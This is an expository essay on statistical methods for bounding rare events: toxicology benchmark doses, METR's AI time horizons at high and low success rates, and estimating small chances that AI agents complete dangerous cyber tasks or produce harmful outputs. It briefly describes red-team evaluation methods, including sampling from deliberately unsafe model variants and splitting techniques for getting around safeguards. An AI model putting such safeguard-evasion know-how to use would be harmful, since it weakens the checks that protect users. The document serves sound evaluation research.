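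A vague prior distorts the estimate less and mainly prevents absurd answers. Teller and colleagues guessed that the spread of their detonators' thresholds was about 5% of the midpoint, or roughly 0.06 amperes, but allowed for the guess to be wrong by a factor of more than 100 in either direction. After they included the data, the estimate fell to 0.033 amperes, much closer to the ordinary probit estimate than their guess was.

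The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) now recommends Bayesian methods for toxicology. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) advises analysts to decide before seeing the results whether to use an informative prior, and to check how much other reasonable priors would change the answer. In one of its examples, with almost no data at low doses, the upper end of the interval was more than 70 times the lower end. Informative priors narrowed the interval, but a prior centred in the wrong place could bias the estimate.

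### Bounding the response rate at one level

An experimenter can avoid fitting a curve by testing many units at a single level. If the chance of a response there is P, the chance of no responses in n trials is (1 − P)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of P for which this chance is exactly 5%:

P_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 trials without a response, the bound is about 14%. For a larger number of trials n, it is close to 3/n. The experimenter must decide in advance how many trials to run and how many responses to allow.

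| Response rate to rule out | Trials needed with no responses | Trials needed with one response |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| More than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| More than 1% | 299 | 473 |

The bound assumes only that the trials are independent and the tested units are representative. If a stronger stimulus never makes a response less likely, the bound also holds at every lower stimulus level. The same calculation applies to an AI agent that fails every attempt at a task.

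Some published upper limits are higher because they come from two-sided 95% intervals, which leave 2.5% in each tail. EPA, for example, gives upper limits of 31%, 17% and 7% for no responses in 10, 20 and 50 animals. The one-sided 95% limits are 26%, 14% and 6%.

If no device responds, the experimenter can conclude only that the 5% point is probably above the tested level. The experimenter also has to test well below the 5% point to have a good chance of seeing no responses. For example, if 59 devices are tested at the true ED01, there is a 45% chance that at least one responds. For the example device, a 90% chance of no responses requires testing at about 26 units, where one device in 560 responds.

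If the formula is right, fitting a curve gives a tighter lower limit than a direct test with the same number of trials. With 59 trials at the two best levels, a typical 95% lower limit for the ED05 would be about 36 units instead of 26. With 299 trials, a typical limit for the ED01 would be about 29 units, compared with 21 for a direct test that has a 90% chance of passing.

But the direct bound doesn't depend on the formula. Suppose the true thresholds follow the Weibull curve with the same mean and spread, which has an ED01 of 24 units. A probit curve fitted to 299 trials would then typically give a lower limit for the ED01 of about 32 units, where 2.2% of devices respond. A successful direct test at 21 units would still show that at most 1% respond there.

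Testing very low rates directly takes too many trials. Meeting the requirement that Fay and colleagues describe would take nearly 30,000 successes in a row. The slides include plans with 36 tests, but 36 successes show only that the failure rate is at most 8%. Fay and colleagues suggest spending trials at the target level only if at least one unexpected result is likely there. Otherwise, they would use all the trials to estimate the midpoint and spread, and rely on the curve.

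### The benchmark dose

Toxicologists face the same problem when they set safe exposures for chemicals. As a compromise, regulators estimate a dose that produces a modest response rate, one an ordinary animal study can measure. They then take the lower confidence limit on that dose and apply safety factors.

The older approach used the "no observed adverse effect level", the highest tested dose without a statistically significant harmful effect. A small study tends to give a higher "safe" dose because it misses effects that a larger one would detect. EPA cites simulations and reanalyses in which the average response at such doses was about 5% to 20% above the background rate.

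Kenny Crump proposed the benchmark dose as an alternative in 1984. For yes-or-no data, it is usually the dose at which

(P(dose) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0)) = 0.10,

where P(0) is the background rate. Toxicologists call this background-corrected response the extra risk. In one of EPA's examples, 2% of untreated animals were affected, so the benchmark dose is where 11.8% are affected in total.

Regulators normally start from the lower 95% confidence limit of this dose, the BMDL. A larger or better-designed study usually has a narrower confidence interval and so a higher BMDL, which reverses the older method's incentive to run small or poorly designed studies.

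The choice of 10% is mainly practical. EPA describes it as near the limit of what most animal cancer studies can detect. It recommends always reporting the 10% dose so that chemicals can be compared, but doesn't make 10% the default for setting safe exposures. Many reproductive and developmental studies can support 5%, and human population studies often use 1%. Writing for EFSA, More and colleagues similarly favor 10% because it requires little or no extrapolation beyond the data. They add that it is close to the response that studies could have missed at the old no-effect levels.

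The two agencies handle uncertainty about the curve differently. Under EPA's 2012 guidance, analysts fit several curves and discard those that fit badly. If the remaining BMDLs are close together, they can use the one from the curve with the best score for fit and simplicity; if not, they may choose the lowest BMDL. EFSA recommends averaging eight curves with Bayesian weights. At a 10% response, the choice between plausible curves usually makes little difference.

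Some studies are too weak to give a reliable estimate even at 10%. EFSA treats a BMDL, the lower limit on the benchmark dose, as suspect if the upper limit is more than 50 times as large, if the central estimate is more than 20 times as large, or if the central estimate is less than a tenth of the lowest dose tested. In a simulation by Aerts and colleagues based on a study of the chemical bisphenol A, only 3% of the bootstrap intervals met the first criterion, compared with 83% of the Bayesian ones.

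The final step is to divide the BMDL by uncertainty factors, commonly 10 for differences between animals and humans and another 10 for differences among humans. More and colleagues keep the same factors whether the starting point is a BMDL or the older no-effect level. This is open to criticism because the right size for the factors may depend on whether the BMDL is for a 10% or a 1% response.

The factors also don't correspond to any particular level of risk. For the example device, the likelihood-ratio limit for the ED10 is 35 units, and dividing by 100 gives 0.35. On the probit, logit and Weibull curves fitted to the same 20 results, the risk at 0.35 units is below one in a million. But if the risk is 10% at 35 units and falls in proportion to the dose below that, the risk at 0.35 units is one in 1,000.

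For carcinogens whose effects may be proportional to dose at low levels, EPA draws a straight line from the BMDL down to the background rate. A one-in-a-million extra risk corresponds to the 10% BMDL divided by 100,000. The animal data determine where the line starts, but its straight shape below that point is a cautious assumption about biology.

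## AI time horizons at success rates other than 50%

Toxicologists estimate the dose that produces a modest response rate, then rely on assumptions to estimate doses for lower rates. Researchers who measure AI agents do something similar. METR's main figure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, and it also publishes an 80% horizon. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is too low a standard and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR's formula gives a horizon for any success rate, so the 95% and 99% horizons are easy to calculate, but they depend heavily on details of the fit that have much less effect on the 50% horizon.

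### METR's model

For most of 2026, METR's test suite contained 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from questions that take a second to projects that take up to 30 hours. METR measures a task's length by timing skilled contractors on it and taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid measurement and use an expert's estimate instead. Each agent attempts each task typically six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

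Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR, sets out the model. The chance that an agent succeeds at a task of length t is

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the agent's 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logit curve on a log scale, running downhill. METR fits h and β separately for each agent by maximum likelihood. Some tasks belong to families of close variants, so each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n. For confidence intervals, METR resamples the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts.

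Setting P(t) equal to p and solving for t gives the p-horizon:

t_p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For an agent with β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the 95% horizon is a nineteenth of it, and the 5% horizon is 19 times as long. These horizons are further apart when β is smaller.

The two ends of the curve are easy to confuse because success falls with task length. If failure counts as the response, the 95% horizon is a low percentile, like an ED05, because 5% of attempts fail at that length. The 5% horizon is a high percentile, like an ED95. A manager who wants to delegate work needs the 95% or 99% horizon, while someone worried that an agent might occasionally complete a very long task needs the 5% horizon.

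### One agent's implied horizons

In March 2026, when Barry wrote, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had the longest 50% horizon of any agent METR had measured, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Barry's figures give an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so the 50% horizon is 10.3 times as long. This ratio equals 4^(1/β), so 1/β is about 1.68 and β is about 0.60. The formula then gives the other horizons.

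| Success rate | Attempts that fail | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 19 seconds |
| 95% | 5% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 50% | 50% | 12 hours |
| 20% | 80% | 120 hours |
| 5% | 95% | 1,700 hours |

The 5% horizon is about 42 working weeks, or 56 times the length of the longest (30-hour) task in the suite. The fitted success rate at 30 hours is still 37%, so every horizon for a success rate below 37% is an extrapolation.

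The implied horizons are so far apart because the curve has a large spread. The scale parameter of this logit curve is 1/β, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 21 in task length, compared with a factor of 1.6 for the example device in earlier sections. An error of half a standard deviation in a percentile would be a factor of 1.26 for the device and 4.6 for Opus 4.6.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

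METR gives several reasons for not reporting time horizons at success rates above 80%. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. The estimate would also be much more sensitive to choices of method and broken tasks.

Even if all 228 tasks were the same length and an agent solved every one, the rule for zero failures would give a 95% upper bound of 1.3% on its failure rate, which is too high to establish 99% success. Running each task more often would not help much, because the 99% refers to all tasks of that length, not only those in the suite. If 2% of the tasks are broken, no agent can score 99% at any length.

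METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have very similar trends. That may be right over several years, but it is a poor guide to any particular agent. On an earlier task suite, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes for the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In its announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR attributes the gap to a flatter success curve, because the improvement was mainly on longer tasks.

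### Failures on easy tasks

Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures can also flatten the whole fitted curve, like the blink in Wichmann and Hill's example. The flatter curve raises a strong agent's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon.

Barry measured the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

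Barry also fitted about a dozen other models to the same data. Some used curves with thicker tails, some gave less weight to surprising results, and some assumed no formula. One gave all agents the same slope β and let only h differ. For Opus 4.6, the time horizon estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%.

The disagreement grows quickly beyond those two success rates. Barry reports only the 50% and 80% horizons, but these determine all the other horizons on a two-parameter curve. The table uses them to extend four of the fits.

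| Fit to Opus 4.6 | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logit curve | 12 h | 1.2 h | 5 min | 19 s | 1,700 h |
| Same, without failures under 15 minutes | 9 h | 2 h | 22 min | 4 min | 220 h |
| Logit curve with a shared slope | 8.4 h | 1.6 h | 15 min | 2 min | 280 h |
| Weibull curve | 11 h | 1.1 h | 3 min | 8 s | 210 h |

The Weibull curve and METR's own curve agree to within 7% at both published success rates but differ by a factor of eight at the 5% horizon. Another of Barry's models has no 99.9% horizon because it caps success at 99.5%, on the grounds that people also make mistakes on trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts.

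To see which models predict best, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and used the rest to predict the agent's results on that family. The shared slope had the lowest error on both measures. METR's curve and the Weibull did about equally well, so this test gives no reason to prefer 1,700 hours to 210.

The success of the shared slope suggests that noise in the individual slopes outweighs any real differences they capture. But a shared slope makes every agent's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about 19%, so the 80% horizon adds no information for comparing agents' reliability.

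When each agent has its own slope, agents can rank differently at 99% than at 50%. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's data with a somewhat different procedure and got 50% horizons of 100 minutes for Claude 4 Opus and 664 minutes for Opus 4.6. The slopes from the same fits imply 99% horizons of about 31 seconds for Claude 4 Opus and 20 seconds for Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro's 50% horizon is a third of Opus 4.6's, but its implied 99% horizon is seven times as long. These reversals seem far more likely to come from a few stray failures on easy tasks than from Opus 4.6 being less reliable on very short tasks.

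A mistake in METR's own code had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR had first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. Those figures imply a 5% horizon of about 3,800 hours, which is more than twice the corrected value, even though the 50% horizon was off by only a fifth.

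### Uncertain lengths and too few long tasks

METR estimates its stimulus levels, which are task lengths, whereas experimenters knew the level almost exactly in most of the experiments described so far. Barry calculates that 80% of individual contractors' times fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of 4.

Errors of this size don't cancel out. The tasks recorded as longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest agents. Some tasks recorded as short are actually long, and failures on those lower the 80% horizon. Barry tried to estimate the size of the bias by adding more noise to the recorded lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. On average this lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40% for METR's type of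 curve and raised the 80% horizon by 10% to 20%. Barry puts little weight on the exact numbers, since adding the same amount of noise sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. Zhao adds that the extrapolation overcorrects if the true lengths scatter around the recorded ones rather than the reverse.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, approached the same problem by carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, which made the confidence intervals for horizons 14% wider. Counting the contractors' failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the recorded times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because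 an error that multiplies all the horizons equally doesn't change how fast they grow. Such an error does change the estimate of how long a task an agent can do today.

The shortage of long tasks matters more than any of this. METR announced in January 2026 that it had increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but agents soon caught up. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks of more than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

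Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. With the slope calculated above, about 26 independent trials at the midpoint would give an interval of the same width. METR had run well over 1,000 attempts, but most were on tasks with lengths far from the agent's midpoint, and repeated attempts at one task add little information.

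A handful of tasks can therefore move the result. When Barry dropped the tasks that METR has published, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from a few machine learning research tasks on which the agent did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

### A flat stretch in the middle

METR also assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They kept a common slope but let difficulty follow a flexible curve in human time that never falls as tasks get longer. The fitted curve is nearly a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, so tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute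 to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

They scored the models on families of tasks left out of the fitting, with 12 measures of accuracy, some of which assess the 50% and 80% horizons directly. Both their models did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12. Most of the improvement came from older systems with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the curves gave almost the same success rates.

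When an agent's success rate barely changes with task length, a high-reliability horizon is a fragile measure, because two curves with almost the same success rates can have very different horizons. The 95% horizon calculated for Opus 4.6 is 5 minutes, which is in the middle of a nearly flat stretch of its curve between 2 and 30 minutes. If the success rate were exactly constant over that stretch, the 95% horizon would have to lie below 2 minutes or above 30.

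### What an 80% success rate averages over

A 50% success rate at a given task length could mean that the agent has an even chance at every task, or that it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours; its 50% horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks on every run, a third on no run, and the remaining third on only some runs.

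Nguyen and Fithian found that across the whole dataset, an AI system's runs at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If METR's curve gave the correct chance of success for each task and runs were independent, this would happen in only about 60% of cases. So the time a task takes humans leaves out much of what makes it hard for an AI system. Chance also makes results vary between runs, but less than expected from the curve alone.

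Whether an agent has a small chance on every task or reliably completes only a few matters most when it can retry. Suppose an agent has a 5% success rate on tasks of a given length. If it has a 5% chance on each task, 10 independent attempts at one task give it a 40% chance of at least one success. If it can reliably do one task in 20 and none of the others, its chance of success on a randomly chosen task stays at 5% however often it tries.

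Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length also affects how an 80% horizon should be defined. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modeled each task's difficulty as scattered around the average for its length. This allows two definitions of the 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, and the "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

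In a probit model, the typical curve has spread s and the marginal curve has spread √(s² + τ²), where s is the spread due to luck between runs and τ is the spread of task difficulty, both on a log scale. Suppose an agent has a 2-hour midpoint, s is a factor of 3 and τ is a factor of 10. The typical and marginal horizons are both 2 hours at 50% success. At 80%, the typical horizon is 48 minutes and the marginal horizon is 14 minutes. At 95%, they are 20 minutes and 2 minutes.

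Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published figure of about 15 minutes. Moss argued that the marginal horizon matters in practice, but that METR was in effect reporting the typical one and so overstated 80% horizons by roughly an order of magnitude.

METR's researchers replied in the comments that their method is closer to the marginal one. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length is already in the data and flattens the curve. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, which the typical horizon would require. Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as a typical horizon, but was not convinced that it was properly marginal either.

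METR's researchers are right about what their curve estimates, but the estimate can still be poor if the curve has the wrong shape. For the newest agent in Moss's data, the typical 80% horizon was around 110 minutes, METR's was 42 minutes and the marginal one was 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had also calculated marginal horizons, using a similar Bayesian model, and got figures about twice as high as METR's for recent agents. Relative to METR's figures, the two marginal estimates differed by more than a factor of ten, although they nominally measured the same quantity.

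The statistician suggested that Moss's marginal horizons were short because the model included tasks whose lengths were only guesses, so errors in the guesses counted as real differences in difficulty. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. Moss agreed that this was possible, and had already warned that treating human times as exact might affect the results. The claim that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long therefore has little support, but the exchange also shows that nobody has estimated them reliably to within a factor of two.

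### Half-lives and repeated runs

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler rule, which Zhao recounts. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of going wrong in each minute's worth of human work, however far it has got. This chance is the hazard, and if it is constant the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The p-horizon is then h log₂(1/p), which does not depend on β. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1.4% of it, and the 5% horizon is 4.3 times as long. An agent with Opus 4.6's 12-hour midpoint would have an 80% horizon of almost 4 hours, a 99% horizon of 10 minutes and a 5% horizon of 52 hours.

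The measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are lower than a constant hazard rate predicts. The ratio is about 10% for Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.5's published figures give 9%. Zhao's fits to ten leading agents on the 228-task suite imply ratios between 10% and 25%. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model, concluding that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Fergus Hamilton had reached a similar result by fitting Weibull curves.

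Zhao shows that a hazard that declines across a set of tasks need not decline within any single task. If half of all tasks give an agent a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half give it 10 hours, the overall hazard starts at 3.5% a minute. By the two-hour mark it is about 0.1%, because hardly any of the successes at that length come from the harder kind of task, yet the hazard within each kind is constant. Zhao proves that any of METR's curves with β ≤ 1, which means an 80% horizon no more than a quarter of the 50% one, could come from a mixture of constant hazards. The same curve could also come from tasks on which the hazard rises.

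Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the curve lacks. In the mixture just described, the agent has a 47% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task. Two runs would both succeed 44% of the time, compared with 22% if every one-hour task were equally hard, because an agent that succeeds once is probably facing one of the easier tasks. Zhao plots the chance of succeeding twice in two runs against task length and measures how far this curve lies to the left of the single-run curve. The closer the two curves are, the more consistent the agent is from run to run.

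Zhao estimates that Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11.1 hours for one run. The 50% horizon for succeeding in both of two runs, calculated from the measured distance, is about 7.6 hours. It would be only 2.6 hours if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's finding that, averaged over agents, the horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon. It would be more than five times shorter if β were 1 and there were no differences between tasks.

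If hazards never rose on average during a task, the one-run and two-run curves would be at least one doubling of task length apart. Zhao found no agent whose 95% interval for this distance was entirely above one doubling. For all five leading agents in the older data, the interval was entirely below one doubling, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task, perhaps because mistakes accumulate.

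This result is weaker than it sounds. In the newer data, it disappears if the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed completing. It also depends on the assumptions that runs are independent, that the curve has a logit shape, and that a long task is like a short one continued. Another possible explanation is that difficulty for AI systems grows faster than human completion time. Zhao argues that researchers would have to test agents on the same task, cut off at several lengths, to tell these explanations apart.

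### Longer tasks

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, along with more open-ended work. Progress on tasks that a program can check stayed on an exponential trend, but agents remained weaker where success depends on judgment.

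The calculations for Opus 4.6 use the old suite. Adding longer tasks removes that suite's worst limitation, because a 20% or even a 5% horizon is no longer an extrapolation once the suite contains tasks that the agent usually fails. However, the lengths of such tasks are mostly estimates, since few people can be paid to spend months on a test. Nguyen and Fithian also warned in October that the straight-line relationship between log human time and difficulty need not hold for longer tasks. Beyond 30 hours, the line could flatten again or become steep, and horizons on either side of that stretch would not be comparable.

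In one of the open-ended tasks, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. With no successes, there is no midpoint or slope to estimate, so the formula can't give a horizon at any success rate.

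## Bounding a small chance of success at a dangerous task

When an AI system fails every run, an evaluator has no curve to fit but can still put an upper bound on the system's chance of success. By the zero-response formula, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 26% after 10 failures in 10 runs and 3% after 100 failures in 100 runs. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often have only one or a few hard tasks that resemble the harm they worry about.

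The bound applies only to the model, prompts, tools, budget and version of the task that were tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can take over simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model could not complete a range called Cooling Tower. A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

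Ten runs of each version would not even be enough to show that the model had improved. If both versions had a 15% success rate, a set of 10 runs would have no successes 20% of the time and three or more 18% of the time.

The change on a harder range, Zero Energy, was too large to be luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while two later models solved every run they completed, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, which puts its success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. (Successes depend on the set-up too: the network had no active defenders, and a router fault gave the models an easier start than AISI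 intended.)

Tighter bounds are expensive. Ruling out a 1% chance of success takes 299 straight failures. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs $168, so at that price 299 runs would cost about $50,000 for a single task.

### Two shortcuts from 2024

When an agent rarely completes a task but often makes partial progress, an evaluator can measure the stages of the task separately. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), for tasks that an agent had never completed. The evaluator divides the task into milestones, starts the agent at each one as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates to estimate its chance of completing the whole task. Broniatowski and Miranda's splitting method for metal fatigue similarly multiplies the probabilities of successive stages.

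*Analyzing DeepMind's probabilistic methods* gives the example of two milestones that an agent passes one time in 20 each, so the whole task has a one in 400 chance. About 95 of 100 full runs would fail at the first milestone and provide no data on the second, and there is a 78% chance that none of the 100 would succeed. Testing each milestone 100 times takes about as much work, because each is only part of the task, and the variance of the estimate is 9.5 times lower.

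If the agent never got past some milestone, Phuong and colleagues brought in a human expert. At each step the model produced several possible actions, a program sorted them from most to least probable, and the expert picked the first that seemed to make progress. Picking the i-th action counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). If an expert picks the first, third and first actions in a three-step task, the estimated chance of success is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

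The last resort was to calculate the probability that the model would produce a human-written solution word for word. This probability leaves out every other solution, so the true chance of success could be many orders of magnitude higher.

### How the shortcuts performed

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested estimates based on milestones and expert help. It used ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete, so that the estimates could be checked against the success rate in full runs. The tasks involved programming, logic and mathematics, and each had two to eight milestones. Agents based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o made 100 full attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, each time continuing from a randomly chosen success at the previous milestone. The expert method used only three runs per task, with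 16 options at each step.

When a full run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimates were accurate. The true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for just one task. But when only the final answer counted, which is usually what matters for safety, the true rate was above the interval for seven of the ten tasks. Six of the ten tasks show the range of results:

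| Task | Full runs with the right final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Calculate a running time | 25% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| Collatz number sequence | 76% | 67% | 14% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

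The true rate was typically about a third higher than the milestone estimate, which might be tolerable. However, the method is meant for rare successes, and only one of the ten tasks had a true rate below 25%. On that task the estimate was too low by a factor of about 30, although with only three successes the factor could be anywhere from 6 to 85. Only seven of 100 attempts had passed the task's first milestone, all with poor solutions that hampered the next stage. Starting the second stage from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate to 4.3%, which was too high.

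Milestone-based estimates of an agent's chance of success are usually too low because they count only the solutions that pass through the milestones. One agent solved a problem using marathons per hour instead of the kilometres per hour used in the milestones. Another task had a step with 12 possible answers, so an agent that failed the previous milestone could still guess correctly. If an agent has a 0.25% chance of succeeding by the planned route and a 1% chance by a route nobody thought of, the estimate is 0.25% but the true chance is about 1.25%. The estimate is therefore closer to a lower bound than to the upper bound that a safety argument needs.

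The expert method failed for a simpler reason, because every step at least halves the estimate, however easy the step is. For the eight-milestone doubling task, which the agent almost always solved, eight first choices in a row give an estimate of one in 256, or 0.4%. Adding a trivial final step, such as printing "hello world", would halve the estimate again. *Analyzing DeepMind's probabilistic methods* concludes that evaluators should not base critical decisions on any of these methods except full runs.

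### Current practice

By 2026, evaluators such as AISI were giving agents large budgets for full runs and reporting partial progress separately, without converting it into a probability. On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished.

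Converting those 16 steps into a probability would require an assumption about how difficulty varies across the steps. If every step were equally likely to stop the agent, an average of 16 would imply that it finishes about 22% of the time. The chance of ten straight failures would then be only 9%, so the later steps are probably harder.

The security company Irregular also reports success rates and the cost of each success. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's success rate in network attack simulations averaged 100%, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also solved a scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests summarising a whole set of tasks by the difficulty at which the success curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10%.

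Risk models still use step-by-step estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the hardest benchmark task that an AI system can solve consistently to elicit estimates of the most plausible success rate for attackers with that system at each step of a scenario. Because these estimates are judgments about people using AI, they can cover harms that nobody could test directly, but no counted runs support them.

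### Sampling rare outputs

The two ideas from 2024 have sounder versions for single outputs of a language model. The expert method is a faulty form of importance sampling, which alters a process to make a rare event more common and then weights the samples to correct for the change. The correct weight for each sample is its probability under the original process divided by its probability under the altered one.

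*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the small chance that a model gives a harmful answer by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of it. The researchers alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, then reweight the sampled answers to correct for the alteration. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

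*SCARCE* (2026) applies the splitting idea to attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply it to a model's internal activity, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The existing methods they examined that search through possible inputs often found no trigger and estimated the probability as zero. Another existing method, which recombines pieces of internal activity, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method was generally less biased, but the overestimating method scored better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit.

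Their models had only one to four layers, and the rare event was a single word or word fragment. An agent's attempt at a long task involves thousands of choices. The importance weights for these choices multiply together, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer might see no harmful answers to 1,000 test queries and then receive billions of queries after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the worst query in a large set from a much smaller sample. They first replace each query's yes-or-no result with its elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives the harmful answer to that query. For a specific answer, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of the answer, even if the model has refused every time.

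Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that far enough into the tail,

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability above 1.7%. If the measured value for one query in 1,000 were 10^−4.5 instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast would be 0.3%, so a threefold error in the measurement becomes a nearly sixfold error in the forecast.

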